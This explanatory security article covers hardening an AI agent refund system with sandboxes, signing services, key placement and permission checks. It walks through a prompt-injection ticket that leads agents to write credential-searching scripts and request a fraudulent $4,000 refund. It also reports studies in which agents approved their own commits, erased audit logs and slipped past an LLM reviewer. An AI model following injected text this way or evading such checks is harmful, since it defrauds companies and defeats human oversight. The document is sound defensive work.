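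AP2's designers expect agents to be deceived and rely on limits in the mandates to contain the damage. The sample agent that Louck and colleagues tested left those limits empty. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a wider security analysis of AP2, also concludes that manipulation before signing can produce a valid set of mandates for a purchase the user didn't intend.

Louck and colleagues built a defence that ties each payment lookup to the current user and compares the cart with the products the agent saw. It blocks the first two attacks without rejecting legitimate purchases. The third attack leaves a cart that matches the listing exactly, so the software can only ask the user to confirm the more expensive choice. It doesn't ask if the user has set a budget, and a false claim could still push the purchase towards the top of that budget.

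A grant for refunds has the same weakness. The $180 request for a $40 overcharge would pass every check on the signature and the grant. Only a comparison with billing records would reveal the error. The payments component should make that comparison itself, using records that neither the customer nor the orchestrator can change.

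## Using a sandbox and signed messages together

The comparison with billing records protects the company only if a hostile script can't edit the records. Signatures also depend on isolation, because if the executor's script can read the orchestrator's signing key, it can forge refund requests.

*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) tested a system for coding agents in which some actions wait for a person's approval and an audit log records changes. When the researchers removed the sandbox around the agent but left the approval step and the log in place, the agent's process could read the SSH key, approve its own commit by editing the stored approvals, and erase log entries.

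A sandbox depends just as much on the components outside it. Docker's *Advanced configurations* warns, for example, that an agent with access to Docker's socket could escape its sandbox. A payments component that pays anyone who writes "orchestrator" in the `from` field would be as dangerous if the script could reach it. In the tests from *Names Are Not Objects*, a sandbox around only the agent's commands blocked 18 of 74 attacks, and those it missed included attacks on the approval step.

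### Where to keep the signing key

An attacker may control only the model's output, through injected text, or may also exploit a flaw in the harness and run code there. What the attacker can do with the orchestrator's key depends on where the company keeps it:

| Location of the key | Attacker controls the model | Attacker also controls the harness |
|---|---|---|
| A file or variable that the agent's commands can read | Can copy the key and sign anything | Can copy the key and sign anything |
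| The harness's memory | Can get the harness to sign harmful requests | Can copy the key |
| A signing service under another user account | Can get harmful requests signed if the service's rules allow them | Can send requests directly to the service, but can't copy the key |
| Hardware | Can get harmful requests signed if they reach the hardware | Can send requests to the hardware, but can't copy the key even with root access |

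The first location is the worst because other programs on the machine may be able to take the key too. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of the Nx software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malware used AI tools already installed on those machines to search for secrets.

Keeping the key in the harness hides it from the model and from sandboxed commands, as long as the harness doesn't pass it to them in an environment variable. But the harness also processes text from strangers, and a flaw in the code that does this can expose the key. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that even dedicated tools for controlling agents can have this weakness. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, for example, runs in the same process as the agents it governs.

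A separate signing service can keep its key in a file that the orchestrator's account can't read. It can also set the time and nonce itself, as PCM's signer does, and apply its own rules before signing. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that spend money, recommends keeping such rules where the agent can't write, such as in a file owned by another account. AESP's guarantee no longer holds if the agent can call the signing functions directly, which would let it skip the rules.

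In a hardware keystore, a security chip creates the signing key and releases only signatures. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, tested how much this helps against prompt injection. When the key was an ordinary file, attacks extracted it in 8 of 36 attempts. Moving it into a hardware keystore left no file to steal. But with the keystore in place and the study's other checks turned off, in 18 of 108 attempts injected text still got agents to sign something the operator hadn't requested.

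The researchers told the models to follow all instructions and excluded a fourth model that resisted nearly every attack, so these rates don't predict what a company would see. Most of the tests also used software that imitates the hardware. The result still supports the main point, because a chip can't check whether a request reflects the operator's wishes, which makes it another confused deputy.

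Sambrook and Sovio stopped all the attacks by adding a commitment. Before the agent reads any outside text, the operator registers the SHA-256 hash of the document to be signed, and ordinary code refuses to sign anything else. This suits a software patch that somebody has already reviewed, but not the refund, because the company doesn't know the amount until the orchestrator has dealt with the ticket.

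Without a commitment, their system asks a person. A language model first compares the request with the user's instructions, but an attacker can easily fool it with a plausible filename. The model let no wrong signatures through in 60 trials when the attacker's file had a name unrelated to the expected `contract.txt`, but it blocked none of the 60 when the researchers renamed the file `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`.

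It must also be impossible to use the key without going through the checks. Git can get a signature directly from the hardware, which skips every check, so Sambrook and Sovio recommend that people's tools and agents use separate keys.

### The hostile ticket against six controls

Suppose the support system has these controls:

- File limits: the executor's microVM contains only Python and the ticket's spreadsheet.
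- Egress limits: the microVM has no network connection.
- Key separation: a service under its own account signs refund requests for the orchestrator and adds the time and nonce.
- Signature check: the payments component accepts only requests with the orchestrator's signature.
- Freshness check: it refuses old timestamps, used nonces and operation identifiers it has already paid.
- Permission check: it pays only what the billing records show the company owes, and only to the customer's registered account. Any other refund needs an approval that a manager has signed with a separate key.

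The ticket about the $40 double charge then goes through the system like this:

1. The harness copies the spreadsheet into a new microVM. The hidden text leads the model to write a script that searches for passwords, but there are none in the microVM.
2. The script tries to contact the attacker's server, and the connection fails.
3. The script reports an overcharge of $4,000. The harness accepts the result because it is a number.
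4. The orchestrator's model, which has also read the hidden text, requests a $4,000 refund to an account that isn't the customer's. The signing service signs the request because it really came from the orchestrator.
5. The payments component finds the signature valid and the request fresh. It refuses to pay because the billing records show a debt of $40 and a different account, and it passes the case to an employee.
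6. The employee corrects the request, and the customer receives $40. An attacker who controls the broker sends the corrected request again, and the payments component refuses the copy.

The next table shows what an attacker could do if the company removed one control and kept the other five.

| Control removed | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| File limits | The script can read other customers' records and change files that programs outside the sandbox later run with network access |
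| Egress limits | The script can attack other services on the company's network or request the cloud machine's own credentials |
| Key separation | An attacker who takes over the orchestrator can copy the key, choose any timestamp and keep signing from another computer |
| Signature check | Anyone who can reach the payments component can forge a manager's approval |
| Freshness check | An attacker who controls the broker can make the company pay an approved goodwill refund repeatedly |
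| Permission check | The company pays $4,000 to the attacker's account |
| None | The attacker can mislead the employee who reviews the case, or make the orchestrator send a false reply |

Only the loss of the permission check lets the original fraud succeed without further effort. Opening the network does limited damage because the only customer file the script can read is the spreadsheet the attacker sent. If the company removed the file limits as well, the script could send out every customer's records. A stolen key is less useful while the permission check works, because the thief can't use it to sign a manager's approval.

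The comparison of aiAuthZ with a policy that checked only arguments suggested that permission checks need reliable identities too. Kodathala also modelled a design with identity tokens but no rules about arguments, and it blocked none of the nine incidents. He attributes this result to a mismatch in scope, because the designers of such tokens expect companies to combine them with a separate policy.

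Even with all six controls, the attacker can still waste employees' time, because somebody has to review every false total, and a tired employee might approve one. None of the controls checks the orchestrator's replies, so hostile text could lead the orchestrator to promise a customer money that the company doesn't owe. Kodathala also warns that a series of individually permitted calls can add up to an unwanted result. For example, several small goodwill refunds might each look reasonable to a different manager.

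### Whether components on one machine need signatures

The executor doesn't need to sign its messages when it shares a machine with the harness, because the kernel already controls which processes can communicate. The harness creates a private pipe when it starts the executor, and only the executor and its child processes have the other end, so any total that arrives through the pipe came from the sandbox. A signature would add no protection, because the signing key would also have to be in the sandbox, where a hostile script could use it to sign a false total.

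The orchestrator and the signing service start separately, so they need a different channel, such as a Unix socket. Arch Linux's *UNIX(7)* explains that a program can ask the kernel for the process, user and group IDs of whoever connected to its socket. According to Arch Linux's *getpeereid(3bsd)*, a program can change the user and group IDs that the other side receives only by connecting under different ones. On Linux, the signing service can also set the socket file's permissions so that only the orchestrator's account can connect. The two programs then need no shared key, and they need no nonces against replay because nobody between them can copy a message.

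Linux also has abstract sockets, which have no file and ignore permissions, so the service must check the IDs itself. The kernel reports the IDs recorded when the connection was made, even if a program later passes the open connection to another program. The harness therefore has to close its connection to the signing service in any process it creates for the executor.

User IDs also can't distinguish two agents that run under the same account. In *Aegis OS* (2026), each agent has its own network proxy, but a sandboxed agent on Linux can see the sockets that lead to other agents' proxies. The system therefore gives each sandbox a random token to present when connecting. Ganesan notes that most desktop operating systems can't prove which process asked for a signature. His design, which nobody has fully built, would sign only for processes that the signing program had launched, though an administrator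 could defeat that check. Running the executor and the orchestrator under separate accounts is simpler.

The objection no longer holds when a message leaves the machine or waits in storage. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* explains that an encrypted connection stops protecting a message once it reaches a queue or broker. Another organisation can't rely on the company's user IDs, and neither can an auditor who reads a log a year later.

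AWS sells a signing service, but it considers connection security and authentication typically sufficient for agents that communicate directly within one trust zone, a group of components with a similar level of trust. In the support system, the refund request and the manager's approval are worth signing because they travel through a broker to the finance department, which may later need evidence of who sent them.

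### What the combination costs

Companies have to replace signing keys from time to time. During a planned change, the payments component must accept both the old and new public keys until the last queued request has arrived. If a key leaks, Ghosh advises receivers to remove it at once, which invalidates everything signed with it, and to treat whatever they have accepted since the leak as unverified. This is more disruptive than a planned change because honest senders have to send their requests again. AWS recommends setting alarms for unusual signing activity and using separate keys for each trust zone, so that one leak affects fewer messages. Companies also have to keep clocks accurate for the freshness check.

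Strict rules block some legitimate work. Kodathala tested aiAuthZ on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, with a rule that allowed payments only to known recipients. The gateway blocked all seven harmful calls that two models made, but it also refused a first payment to a new recipient, which lowered the share of legitimate tasks completed when there was no attack from 100% to 80%. No attack achieved its goal even without the gateway, so in this test the gateway reduced task completion without reducing the number of successful attacks.

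The sandbox can also prevent signing. Apache Magpie's *sandbox troubleshooting* describes a filter in Claude Code's Linux sandbox that stops commands from creating Unix sockets. A signed Git commit then fails because Git can't contact the program that holds the key. The only setting that lifts the filter gives commands access to every Unix socket, possibly including Docker's. The alternative is to make the commit outside the sandbox. A small tool outside the sandbox that signs one reviewed commit would be safer than either option, but somebody has to write and maintain it.

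Signing takes little time unless a model reviews each request. In Sambrook and Sovio's tests, a signature from a security chip took about 350 milliseconds. With a model's review, the total rose to about 1.4 seconds, and the model could handle fewer than one request per second. A support team could probably accept that speed for refunds, but it would be too slow for a busy service that signed every message.

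The extra code may be the biggest drawback, because each new component can have flaws. Ghosh lists 29 attacks, mistakes and trust assumptions in PCM's specification, most of which came to light while he was building, reviewing or testing the system. In one, two programs interpreted an IP address with a leading zero differently, so an agent could produce proof that it had contacted a server it had never reached. The support system needs less of this code if it signs only refund requests and managers' approvals. Signing its local messages as well would add keys and code to channels that the kernel can already authenticate.
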